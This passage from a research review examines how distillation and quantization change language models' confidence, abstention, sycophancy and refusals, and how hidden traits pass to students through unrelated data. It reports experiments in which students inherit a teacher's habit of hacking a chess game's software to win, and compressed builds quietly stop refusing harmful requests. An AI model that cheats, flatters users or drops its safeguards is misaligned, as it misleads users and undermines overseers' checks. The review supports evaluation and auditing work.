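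This works only if the teacher can reject an answer already in its context. A teacher trained mostly on text where confident statements follow answers may continue that pattern.

### When the teacher has seen the answer

Some developers now use a model as its own teacher, a method known as on-policy self-distillation. The model receives only the question when it acts as the student, but as the teacher it also receives a demonstration of a good solution or feedback on an earlier attempt. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Developers deliberately give the teacher this extra information to make it worth imitating.

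*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that distilling from a teacher with extra information makes the student overconfident. Developers choose information that helps, so the teacher's average success rate on a question is higher than the student's. If the information were a random sample, helpful and misleading cases would balance and the two rates would be equal. A teacher that has read the solution might be right 98% of the time on questions that the student gets right 40% of the time, and a student that learns the teacher's confidence will report 98% confidence.

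They tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on science questions and software tool use. Each cell of this table is average stated confidence minus accuracy, so a smaller value means less overconfidence.

| Model and task | Original | Distilled with demonstrations | Distilled with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7 − 31.0 = 58.7 | 97.2 − 49.1 = 48.1 | 93.5 − 80.6 = 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 97.1 − 64.7 = 32.4 | 99.6 − 67.6 = 32.0 | 97.3 − 66.2 = 31.1 |
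| Olmo-3-7B, science | 83.1 − 33.8 = 49.3 | 88.2 − 45.2 = 43.0 | 94.9 − 63.0 = 31.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 91.1 − 54.4 = 36.7 | 98.1 − 67.6 = 30.5 | 98.5 − 68.0 = 30.5 |

Distillation raised confidence in all eight cases reported by Zhang and colleagues, but it raised accuracy more, so every distilled model was less overconfident than its original. They nevertheless write that distillation made overconfidence worse. The originals were already so confident that the gap between confidence and accuracy had little room to grow. The results do support the narrower claim that the method pushes stated confidence toward 100% whether or not the model's accuracy justifies it. In Qwen3 models distilled with demonstrations, confidence stayed close to 100% from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights.

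Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a right answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. For Qwen3-8B on the tool test, this fell from 39.6% to 8.5% after distillation with demonstrations. The measure gives no credit for ties, so the 8.5% mostly reflects how often the model gave different answers the same confidence, and AUROC would probably be much closer to 0.5. The other changes were mixed. Olmo's figure fell from 48.8% to 39.7% on science and rose from 35.1% to 50.3% on tools.

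Their remedy for the knowledge mismatch replaces the confidence statement in each training text with the student's own success rate on that question, measured over several attempts (eight was enough). The student still learns its answers from the teacher. Compared with ordinary distillation with demonstrations, this change lowered calibration error by 0.09 to 0.25 and hardly affected accuracy, apart from small gains on the tool test.

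The improvement carried over to material outside the training. After training only on tools, Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.36 on chemistry questions with the remedy and 0.60 without it. On the tool test, the remedy brought Qwen's average confidence within a point of its accuracy, but its calibration error was still 0.23, so it must have been too confident on some answers and not confident enough on others.

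### Distilled reasoning models

DeepSeek-R1 is a large model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek used its output to train smaller students, which became some of the best-known distilled models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes them as existing Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models trained further on that output, with about 800,000 samples for the Qwen students. The students learned from R1's text without its probabilities, and their starting models came from other developers, so all the conditions for a knowledge mismatch were present.

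R1, the teacher, fits the worked example fairly well. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models, including DeepSeek's, mostly state between 90% and 100% confidence. On easier tests, their accuracy was high enough to hide any overconfidence. Overconfidence would show much sooner in a student that copied the teacher's stated confidence but not its accuracy. The cleanest test would put the same questions to R1, a student and the model the student started from, and compare their stated confidence with their accuracy. The available studies each cover a different part of the problem.

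*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a distilled model with 32 billion weights had picked up expressions of doubt such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe" from its teacher. The original model and a version trained with reinforcement learning alone rarely used them. Blocking these words made the distilled model's reasoning worse, so they seem to help it reason and not just imitate a style. But a "perhaps" in the middle of a calculation reveals little about how sure the model is of its final answer.

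*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. It tested whether models respond to the difficulty of a problem as people do. The average correlation with human difficulty was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the students' starting models and 0.34 for the students. A student that no longer distinguishes hard problems from easy ones has a poor basis for deciding when to express doubt. But the difference between R1 and its students was only just statistically significant, and the study did not measure confidence.

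Distilled reasoning models sometimes abstain. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested several models on factual questions with increasing amounts of reasoning. When more reasoning eliminated a wrong answer from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model declined to answer, rather than answering correctly, in 88.8% of cases. But with more reasoning, gpt-oss-20b began to guess at questions it had previously declined, and these guesses accounted for 95% of its new hallucinations on one test. Comparing abstention between teacher and student therefore requires giving both the same amount of reasoning.

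*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students answered correctly before distillation and got wrong afterward. It attributes some of the failures to overconfidence that the teacher acquired through reinforcement learning and passed on, which led the student to invent answers when it should have been unsure. In other cases, the student reached the right answer, kept rechecking it and switched to a wrong one. When the teacher continued from the same partial text, it stayed correct 89 to 95% of the time. The student knew enough to find the answer in these cases, but had copied the teacher's habit of checking without its judgment about when to stop. The paper selected only failures, so it doesn't measure how often distillation causes them.

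Distillation doesn't always increase hallucination. *Hide to See* (2026) distilled a model that answers questions about images from 8 billion weights into a smaller one with 2 billion. On a test of whether particular objects appear in a picture, the smaller model's accuracy was 88.5% before ordinary distillation and 88.7% after. The student sees the same image as the teacher, so under the knowledge-mismatch argument, distillation should do little harm here.

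### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up habits that its training data doesn't show. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The student then answers "cat" more often when asked for its favorite animal.

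The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) summarizes a mathematical reason given by Cloud and colleagues. If the two models share their starting weights, a small training step on any of the teacher's output either moves the student toward the teacher or has no effect in that direction. Shared starting weights are not always necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered many subjects.

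R1's students are less likely to inherit traits in this way because they started from other developers' models. A student made with NVIDIA's Minitron recipe starts as a pruned copy of its teacher, so the two share many of their starting weights. But the experiments described here used complete copies, and pruning may weaken the effect.

Subliminal learning is also fragile. Most experiments use LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaked at a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the instruction at the start of a conversation. A student that had learned a preference for wolves named them in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. *Subliminal Steering* (2026)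 found meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models.

Training data can carry a teacher's trait even when the student doesn't acquire it. Hu and colleagues developed a method that searches for the instruction that best explains a set of training data. Given only the numbers, it recovered an instruction that named the teacher's favorite animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It also worked on data that had not changed the student's behavior. After small changes to the training procedure, students that had not acquired the trait began to do so.

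Students can also inherit more complex behavior. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by hacking the software. Students trained on its number sequences, using its probabilities rather than the text alone, tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. In another experiment, students trained on probabilities acquired some of the teacher's ability to predict the output of a small random network, while those trained on text acquired none. Imitating probabilities may therefore help preserve a teacher's uncertainty but also transmit its hidden traits more strongly. All the students in *Beyond Owls* used LoRA, so the study doesn't address the objection that the effect vanishes in full training.

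### Whether honesty traits pass this way

Sycophancy is the one honesty-related trait with direct evidence, and the best of it comes from Madl. The experiment first trained a teacher to agree with users' factual claims whether or not they were true. A student then learned from the teacher's probabilities on other prompts, but the training ignored words of agreement and correction such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong". To avoid counting a general tendency to say yes, Madl measured

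transfer = change in agreement with false claims − change in agreement with true claims

The student acquired 63% of the teacher's effect, with little variation across three runs. The effect remained even when up to a thousand other words that might reveal the teacher's opinion were ignored. In versions with 3 and 4 billion weights, a separate model also rated the students' freely written replies as more sycophantic.

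However, the training prompts still contained users' claims, which are what trigger sycophancy. Madl acknowledges that this differs from learning sycophancy from unrelated data such as numbers. In practice, a developer can't remove a teacher's sycophancy by deleting phrases like "you're right" from its answers.

In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) trained a GPT-2 model to be sycophantic, had it generate number sequences, and fine-tuned a well-behaved GPT-2 on them. After about 250 sequences, the student's sycophancy rate was around 94%. With more sequences, its truthfulness also fell below that of students trained on an ordinary GPT-2's numbers. This would be the clearest case of honesty traits passing through unrelated data, but the evidence is weak. GPT-2 is a very small model from 2019, and the researchers scored replies by their similarity to reference answers, so damaged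 text can score as sycophantic or false.

None of these experiments tested whether a teacher's calibration or its habit of abstaining can pass through unrelated data, but a related study suggests that information about a teacher's behavior can. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gave teachers hidden quirks, such as becoming much peppier as a conversation goes on, and found that their students admitted to the quirk when asked. The training data contained only single exchanges, which can't show a change over a conversation. For some quirks, the admissions became common early in distillation and then declined, so the result depends on when during training the student is asked.

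### Quantizing a preference learned this way

Many developers distill a model and then quantize it. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) tested how quantization affects a subliminally learned trait. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number sequences from a teacher that preferred pandas, and two control copies on numbers from a neutral teacher. They trained two more copies on text that mentioned pandas openly, stopping when the preference was about as strong as in the first pair. They then compressed the models with NF4 and with HQQ, another rounding method that needs no fitting data. The table gives the average probability that a model answers "panda" when asked for a favorite animal.

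| Version | Controls | Learned from numbers | Learned from panda text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 17.3% | 53.1%, 55.8% | 50.8%, 51.2% |
| HQQ, 8-bit | 17.1% | 56.5%, 56.9% | 51.6%, 52.1% |
| HQQ, 4-bit | 16.9% | 60.9%, 66.9% | 50.0%, 51.6% |
| NF4, 4-bit | 18.1% | 27.9%, 29.5% | 53.0%, 51.3% |

The two 4-bit methods, HQQ and NF4, made rounding errors of almost the same size but had opposite effects on the hidden preference. Measured as the difference from the controls, the preference rose to about 1.3 times its original strength under HQQ and fell to about 0.3 times under NF4. The openly taught preference hardly changed under either method.

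Masud and Shefa also shuffled HQQ's rounding errors within each group of 64 weights. The hidden preference ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original strength, depending on the arrangement. This agrees with Kaya's finding for refusals. Reversing the sign of every error lowered the students' panda rate by about 9 points, but the controls' rate fell too, so the preference weakened by only a tenth.

Measuring the internal direction associated with the preference would not have predicted these changes. That direction kept about 90% of its alignment with the original under both HQQ and random noise of the same size, but HQQ raised the panda rate, while the noise lowered it by 1 to 22 points.

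It isn't clear that the instability comes from subliminal learning itself. The students that learned from numbers trained for 342 steps, while those that learned from panda text trained for nine, so their weights had changed by different amounts. Matching the students' average panda rate also doesn't match their margins. A model that outputs "panda" half the time on every prompt has the same average as one that always outputs it on half the prompts and never on the rest, but rounding would affect the first model much more.

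The study covers one harmless preference in one model, and sycophancy might behave differently. Madl found that storing weights in a less precise 16-bit format throughout training cut the transfer of single-word preferences about tenfold in one model family, but barely reduced the transfer of sycophancy. Madl lowered the precision during training, whereas Masud and Shefa rounded the weights afterward, so Madl's result doesn't show whether rounding to 4 bits would make a sycophantic student more or less sycophantic.

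## Whether honesty degrades before capability

Many people suspect that compression degrades a model's honesty before its capabilities. If so, someone who tests only capabilities would approve compressed models that guess more often or give in to users more easily. Whether the evidence supports this depends on what "before" means and which capability honesty is compared with.

### Three meanings of "before"

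The claim that honesty degrades before capability could mean that honesty suffers a *larger loss* than capability at the same level of compression. It could mean an *earlier loss*, where testers can detect a drop in honesty at 5 bits, for example, but knowledge scores don't drop until 4 bits. Or it could mean a *hidden loss*, where a compressed model is less honest but its standard benchmark scores look unchanged.

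Whether honesty degrades before capability can depend on whether "before" means a larger loss or one that is detectable earlier. Suppose a 4-bit build loses 5 points on a 100-question honesty test and 2 points on a 14,000-question knowledge test, from original scores of about 60% on both. The honesty loss is larger. But if the original and 4-bit models' answers are independent, the sampling error on the difference is about 7 points for honesty and 0.6 for knowledge, so a tester would detect only the knowledge loss and conclude that capability degraded first. Honesty tests are usually much smaller than knowledge tests, which biases any search for the earlier loss toward capability.

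### Seventeen compressed models

The broadest data on the larger-loss claim come from von Rad and colleagues, who compressed Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with seven methods. They pruned with Wanda and SparseGPT, quantized with AWQ, GPTQ and SmoothQuant, and took existing students made with Minitron and Low-Rank Clone. (Low-Rank Clone shrinks the teacher's weight matrices during distillation instead of cutting parts out first.) With two pruning patterns and two Minitron students, this gave 17 compressed models. Each score is the average share of the original's result that the compressed model keeps over N tests:

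retention = (100 / N) × Σ (compressed score / original score)

The knowledge score covers five multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. The reasoning score covers two sets of math problems and one set of graduate-level science questions, and instruction following is measured by a single test. The truthfulness score combines results on factual questions, correction of false claims, hallucination and sycophancy.

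| Model | Version | Knowledge | Reasoning | Instruction following | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ, 4-bit | 99.8% | 87.4% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.9% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 93.0% |
| | SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 97.2% | 87.6% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| | Wanda, 50% | 83.7% | 40.2% | 73.0% | 88.7% |
| | Wanda, 2:4 | 61.1% | 30.7% | 43.5% | 55.7% |
| | SparseGPT, 50% | 85.5% | 47.5% | 88.3% | 92.1% |
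| | SparseGPT, 2:4 | 67.7% | 29.9% | 51.8% | 84.4% |
| | Minitron-Depth | 92.3% | 47.0% | 49.4% | 71.5% |
| | Minitron-Width | 95.1% | 61.4% | 44.7% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AWQ, 4-bit | 99.0% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 92.8% |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.1% | 99.1% | 91.1% | 94.4% |
| | SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 99.5% | 97.5% | 95.6% | 95.0% |
| | Wanda, 50% | 90.4% | 79.2% | 84.4% | 93.6% |
| | Wanda, 2:4 | 82.8% | 50.5% | 71.1% | 87.2% |
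| | SparseGPT, 50% | 93.4% | 76.5% | 68.9% | 96.6% |
| | SparseGPT, 2:4 | 85.2% | 46.8% | 73.3% | 90.8% |
| | Low-Rank Clone | 91.9% | 57.3% | 91.1% | 96.2% |

One entry appears to be wrong. The published sub-scores for Llama with SparseGPT and the 2:4 pattern give a truthfulness of 74.9%, not 84.4%.

The AWQ copy of Llama lost more truthfulness than knowledge but less truthfulness than reasoning, so it supports both sides of the argument. The next table counts how many of the 17 models lost more truthfulness than each capability. The last column leaves out the sycophancy score because its scale is so small that tiny changes distort the average.

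| Compared with | Truthfulness lost more | Truthfulness lost more, without sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 9 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
| Multilingual and cultural tests | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| Reasoning | 4 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| Instruction following | 4 of 17 | 2 of 17 |

Truthfulness therefore fell more only when compared with knowledge, and even then in only about half the models. The result also depended on the compression method, as all six quantized copies lost more truthfulness than knowledge, but seven of the eight pruned copies lost more knowledge.

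With sycophancy excluded, the truthfulness scores of the four 4-bit copies are still 1.5 to 3.8 points below their knowledge scores. The gap is largest for Llama's AWQ copy, which keeps about 96% of the original's truthfulness by this measure, but it could be noise. Eight of the truthfulness datasets have only 100 items each, and the standard error on the 96% would be about 3.5 points if the original's and the copy's answers were independent. The true error is probably smaller because both models answered the same questions, but von Rad and colleagues give confidence intervals only for the capability scores. The interval for this copy's reasoning, 77 to 98%, is too wide to show whether the copy lost more reasoning or more truthfulness.

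Minitron-Width looks like the best case for the claim that honesty degrades before capability, since it kept 95% of its knowledge but 54% of its truthfulness. Most of the lost truthfulness came from answering fewer factual questions correctly (51.8% fell to 21.5%) and correcting fewer false claims (66.8% fell to 35.1%). It also kept less than half of its instruction following, so some answers may have been marked wrong because their form was unusable. The Llama copy pruned with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern scored 1.7% on TruthfulQA, which is hard to explain by false beliefs alone. Losing some of the ability to answer questions in a chat makes a model less useful, but not necessarily less honest.

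Guessing distorts the comparison in the other direction. The original Qwen scored 23% on a test of hallucination in dialogue, and its copy pruned with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern scored 50%. If the test asks for yes-or-no judgments, random guessing would also score about 50%, so damage that turns answers into guesses would count as an improvement in truthfulness. Guessing also raises knowledge scores. A model that guessed on every multiple-choice question would keep about 43% of Llama's knowledge score but get almost none of the math problems right. This difference explains part of the apparent gap between knowledge and reasoning.

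Two parts of the study come closer to testing abstention. One uses 100 questions from SQuAD 2.0, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. Llama's score fell from 31% to 24% with AWQ and 21% with GPTQ, while Qwen's fell only from 35% to 31% with AWQ and 33% with GPTQ. The study doesn't report results for the unanswerable questions separately, so the drops could reflect fewer correct answers or fewer correct abstentions.

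The other benchmark is BBQ, in which "unknown" is sometimes the right answer. Von Rad and colleagues count it as a test of cultural capability, and its 58,492 questions leave very little sampling error. Llama's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 56.8% in the 8-bit SmoothQuant copy, which kept 97% of its knowledge. BBQ scores fell proportionally more than knowledge in five of the six quantized copies. This is better evidence than the truthfulness average that honesty declines more than knowledge. But accuracy also falls when a model says "unknown" too often, and the published total doesn't separate that error from giving an answer when "unknown" is correct.

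Across the 17 models, truthfulness, robustness and ethics had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90 with overall performance. Truthfulness was at the low end of that range, and its correlation with the knowledge score alone was only about 0.5. Some of the correlation is built in, because the truthfulness score includes factual questions. The correlations also can't establish whether truthfulness or capability degraded first.

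Safety had no such link, with a correlation of −0.04. That contrast is less certain because the classifier that scored replies to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) matched human readers' judgments on only 8 of 13 checked examples. Another reason for doubt is that the same score, 90.97, appears for three pruned Llama copies on one test and for the original Qwen on another.

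### The order depends on the capability

Other studies find that some capabilities degrade before others. Jin, Clement and colleagues (*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, 2023) pruned six base models with up to 33 billion weights and measured what share of the weights they could remove before accuracy fell by 5% of its original value. The limit was 30 to 40% for factual questions with no supporting text, 50 to 60% when the prompt contained the answer, and 70% when the prompt contained a made-up answer that contradicted the facts and the task was to repeat it.

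Differences between the tests may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding by von Rad and colleagues that knowledge survives best. Recognizing the right option on a multiple-choice test is easier than producing it, and the tasks that survived pruning in the earlier study needed much less reasoning than a long math problem. In the newer study, too, Wanda pruning at 50% left Llama with 84% of its multiple-choice knowledge but only 66% of its score on the factual questions in the truthfulness test.

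The result on made-up answers suggests that pruning could make models more sycophantic. A pruned model that recalls fewer facts but still readily accepts information in the prompt has less knowledge it can use to reject a user's false claim. Jin and colleagues did not test how their models respond to disagreement.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, compared how much compression harms mathematics, code and question answering. They tested twelve models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, once with 30% of the weights pruned and once with the weights rounded to 4 bits. They measured the drop in the log-probability each model gave to reference answers, in nats (natural-log units) per token. Capabilities declined "unevenly and in no fixed order", and the size of the change varied a hundredfold across models at the same setting. In a separate set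 of smaller models, pruning sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the probability of the reference answers to questions.

Cheng and colleagues did not measure honesty. They used simple rounding and 64 test items per capability, so a model carefully quantized with GPTQ might behave more regularly. Still, if mathematics fails first in one model and question answering in another, there is no single point at which "capability" degrades to compare honesty against.

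How much capability a model loses to compression also depends on its size. On grade-school math, von Rad and colleagues found that AWQ preserved 97% of the accuracy of Qwen3-8B but only 73% of that of Qwen3-0.6B. A small loss of honesty would probably appear before the loss of reasoning in the larger model but after it in the smaller one.

### Losses that standard tests miss

The hidden-loss claim is easier to establish because one clear case is enough. Early work gave reason to look for one. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) found that compression sometimes reduced toxic output while worsening how models represented social groups, and that it affected some groups more than others. Later papers cite Hong and colleagues' (2024) study of the trustworthiness of compressed models as evidence that a compressed model can remain useful but behave worse.

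*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a quantized model that keeps its text quality also keeps its safety, using 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights, in GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ formats. Kadadekar called a build a hidden danger if its text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved while its refusal of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Nine builds met this definition, including seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B gained 8.5 points on a measure of similarity to reference texts, but its refusal of harmful requests fell by 68 points. No GGUF build at Q4_K_M or higher precision met the definition.

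These are clear hidden losses of refusal rather than honesty. The tests also included TruthfulQA, but Kadadekar does not report how truthfulness changed in each build. Small changes would have been hard to detect anyway, because the two AI judges agreed on only 73.8% of TruthfulQA answers, compared with 91.1% of replies to harmful requests. A separate check of 17 of the builds found no link between changes in confidence and the loss of refusal. A build can evidently stop refusing without a matching change in confidence, but this check provides little evidence about whether its confidence was still accurate.

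Another headline result is that each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure was positively correlated in some models and negatively correlated in others. About 35 of the 36 would split this way even if quality and safety were unrelated, because the chance of a given pairing having the same sign in all six models would be 1 in 32. The result shows that quality is a poor guide to safety, but not that the two tend to move in opposite directions.

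The SmoothQuant Llama kept 97% of its knowledge score but fell 22 points on BBQ, the closest any honesty result comes to a hidden loss. Someone who checked only the knowledge score would have missed that fall, but the math tests would have shown a problem, because accuracy on one set dropped from 30.2% to 24.0%. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that developers choose and tune compression methods on knowledge tests, which would explain why those scores hold up best. If they are right, a stable knowledge score is weak evidence about any other behavior, including honesty.

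Changes in individual answers need to be counted separately from changes in the average, because they can cancel out, as the flips do in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. If abstentions changed in the same way, some users would get a guess where the original model abstained, and others would get an abstention where it guessed, but the compressed model would be no less honest on average.

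### Habits learned late in training

Honesty may degrade before capability because a model learns it later. Developers teach a model to admit ignorance and resist flattery near the end of training, and this stage may change each weight by less than the rounding step used in quantization. Rounding might then erase those changes and leave older knowledge intact.

Rounding removes some small changes but exaggerates others, so the conclusion doesn't follow. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.05, a late-training change from 0.130 to 0.135 disappears, because both values round to 0.15. A change from 0.123 to 0.128 becomes ten times larger, because the rounded value goes from 0.10 to 0.15. A change of 0.005 crosses a rounding boundary about one time in ten and moves the stored weight by 0.05 when it does, so the average change is still 0.005. A habit that depends on millions of weights should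 therefore survive on average, with some added noise.

A behavior that depends on a few weights is more vulnerable to compression. Shapira and colleagues made models less sycophantic by zeroing only 1,000 weights, so some behavior related to honesty does depend on few weights. Pruning doesn't selectively undo late training, because it deletes a weight's older value along with the recent change.

The available experiments mostly count against the argument:

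- Models also learn to follow instructions late in training, and the AWQ copies of Llama and Qwen scored exactly the same as their originals on that test. With only 300 prompts, though, a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed.
- In the experiment by Masud and Shefa, a preference for pandas that a model had learned in only nine training steps barely changed under quantization, so a brief lesson can survive rounding.
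- Kadadekar found that neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons. This fits the idea that late-learned behavior is more exposed, but the ratio was no higher in the builds that lost their refusals.

### What the fitting data covers

A second argument concerns the sample text that guides compression. If that text never requires a model to say "I don't know", the method has no reason to protect the weights behind that reply. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara turns this into a formula. It assumes that a quantizer allows more error in weights that matter less on the fitting data, and it gives a lower limit on the error in a behavior's margin:

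variance of the margin error ≥ θ‖s‖² / C

Here, s measures how strongly each weight affects the margin, θ is the overall error allowance, and C is the behavior's *coverage*, or how much those weights matter on the fitting data. Suppose recalling a fact depends on one weight with a coverage of 4, and abstaining depends equally strongly on another with a coverage of 0.25. If θ and ‖s‖ are both 1, the margin error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for recall and 2 for abstention. If both margins are 2, recall fails about 0.003% of the time and abstention about 16%.

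The formula is sound under its assumptions, but those assumptions fit some methods better than others. Plain rounding uses no fitting data, while GPTQ gives every weight the same number of bits and uses the data to offset errors. Applying the formula to honesty also requires evidence that honest behavior has low coverage. For social bias, Ferrara infers low coverage because open-ended bias gets worse while capability stays steady, which is the pattern the formula is supposed to explain.

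That pattern is uncertain. On the main test, one AI judge found stereotypes in 4.2%, 5.3% and 7.8% of answers as precision fell from about 5 bits to 1. An independent judge found them in 23.8%, 26.7% and 26.6%. Ferrara calls the increase provisional, and the results include no full-precision figure. The evidence from a second test is stronger. As precision fell from about 5 bits to 3, biased continuations rose from 3.5% to 21.9% according to the first judge and from 13.5% to 23.0% according to the second, while accuracy on a knowledge test fell by less than 2 points.

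As a more direct check, Von Rad and colleagues changed the fitting data from web text to math and science questions and compressed the models again.

| Model and method | Test | Usual fitting data | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SparseGPT 50% | Grade-school math | 36.9% | 55.0% |
| Llama, SparseGPT 50% | MMLU | 48.3% | 56.9% |
| Qwen, SparseGPT 50% | Harder math | 43.2% | 59.0% |
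| Llama, AWQ | Grade-school math | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| Llama, AWQ | HellaSwag | 79.2% | 72.5% |
| Qwen, AWQ | Grade-school math | 86.6% | 84.5% |
| Qwen, AWQ | HellaSwag | 79.6% | 54.7% |

Pruned models improved substantially on the kind of task in the new data. Quantized models showed no consistent gain in reasoning, and von Rad and colleagues conclude that quantization is less sensitive to the fitting data than pruning is. But quantized Qwen lost 25 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday text, when the fitting data no longer resembled that text. A poor choice of data can therefore damage a skill it doesn't cover, even in a 4-bit model.

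However, adding examples of a behavior doesn't necessarily protect it. In *Fair-GPTQ* (2025), a bias score based on word co-occurrence, where lower is better, was 43.0 for the 16-bit model and between 58.1 and 64.4 for GPTQ copies, whether the fitting data was web text or either of two sets of sentences about stereotypes. Changing what the method optimizes worked better. With one of the stereotype sets as fitting data, a version of GPTQ that also penalizes bias lowered the score of a 4-bit Mistral from 83.2 to 52.0. Ordinary GPTQ is designed to reproduce each layer's output on the fitting data, and it gives no extra weight to the small differences that determine whether an answer is biased.

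The same limitation could apply to honesty. When Fu and colleagues added TruthfulQA answers to the fitting data for a pruned Llama, the share of its answers that were truthful rose by less than a percentage point. The argument from fitting data is therefore plausible for pruning and partly right for quantization, but it gives no reason to expect honesty to degrade before other skills. Any skill missing from the fitting data is vulnerable in the same way, as the skill tested by HellaSwag was.

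### Small margins and earlier failure

The remaining argument is that honest answers win by small margins, so errors in the weights overturn them first. It leads to a definite prediction about earlier loss. Since each extra bit roughly halves the error, Ferrara derives the lowest number of bits b that keeps the chance of a flip below a chosen limit:

b ≥ log₂(√κ × z / m)

Here m is the margin, κ is how sensitive the margin is to rounding, and z depends on the limit (1.64 for a 5% chance). Halving the margin requires exactly one more bit. If recalling a fact with a margin of 3 is safe at 4 bits, an equally sensitive abstention with a margin of 1.5 needs 5 bits, and one with a margin of 0.75 needs 6.

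The weak point is the premise that honest replies have smaller margins than recalled facts. Uncertain answers do change more often, but none of these studies compared the two kinds of margin in the same model. A small margin also reduces honesty only if the honest reply usually starts out ahead, because otherwise flips in the two directions cancel out.

Ferrara's tests of Qwen3.6-27B at several levels of precision are an indirect check on whether honesty degrades before capability. They included the ambiguous BBQ questions, where "unknown" is the correct answer, and two capability tests.

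| Measured bits per weight | Ambiguous questions | Knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | Grade-school math |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97.2% | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| 5.24 | 97.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| 2.79 | 97.4% | 93.4% | 97.3% |
| 1.13 | 96.8% | 87.7% | 96.7% |

In this model, knowledge declined but abstention did not. The 1.13-bit version was made with a different low-bit procedure, so rounding alone may not explain its lower knowledge score. The model may also have seen BBQ-style questions in training, which would give it unusually wide margins on them. In the smaller models that Rath and Maliakkal tested, "unknown" answers fell by 13 points at 3 bits, but their experiments included no matching test of knowledge.

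When Khan and colleagues quantized two small Qwen3 models in steps, calibration worsened at the same step as accuracy.

A proper test of whether honesty degrades before capability would first measure the full-precision model's margins for recalled facts and for abstentions. The tester could then use the formula to predict the bit width at which each should fail, and compare the predictions with results from versions of the model quantized to between 8 and 3 bits, using the same number of questions for recall and abstention.

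## What this means for publishing and running open-weight models

A developer's test of a model's honesty at full precision is only a rough guide to the honesty of the copies that people run. Those copies come from the developer, volunteers who convert models, or companies that host models for paying users. How much each group discloses about its builds affects who can test them.

### Who makes the compressed copies

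Some developers train for low precision and release the result. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* comes with native 4-bit weights, made with the same method as Kimi K2 Thinking's. Moonshot can therefore test exactly what people will run, but outsiders have no 16-bit original to compare it with. Other developers, such as Qwen, publish a compressed copy alongside the original. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, has listed 7.67 million downloads for Qwen3.8-27B and 5.2 million for its 8-bit copy.

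Volunteers make most GGUF builds. Qwen itself published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). In *Local AI is having its moment!*, Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, counted 176,000 public GGUF models in May 2026 and reported that monthly additions had risen from about 5,100 to 9,200 in eight months. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers, many of whom quantize and redistribute other people's models, accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. These figures are only a rough measure of use, because automated systems inflate download counts and a company can download a model once and serve it to any number of users (*The ATOM Report*, 2026).

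Publishers disclose little about how they make these builds. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories, which came from 61 publishers. Only 19 model cards gave the version of llama.cpp used, and none gave enough information to meet the paper's standard for reproducing the build. Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories and matched one using only what the cards disclosed. They matched seven after adding a compiler setting and, where the publisher had departed from the standard preset, the number of bits for each part of the network. In some files labeled Q4_K_M, the publisher had kept certain parts at 32 bits and stored others at 5, 6 or 8. An honesty result therefore applies to a particular file, and testers should publish that file's hash (a short code computed from its contents) with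 the score.

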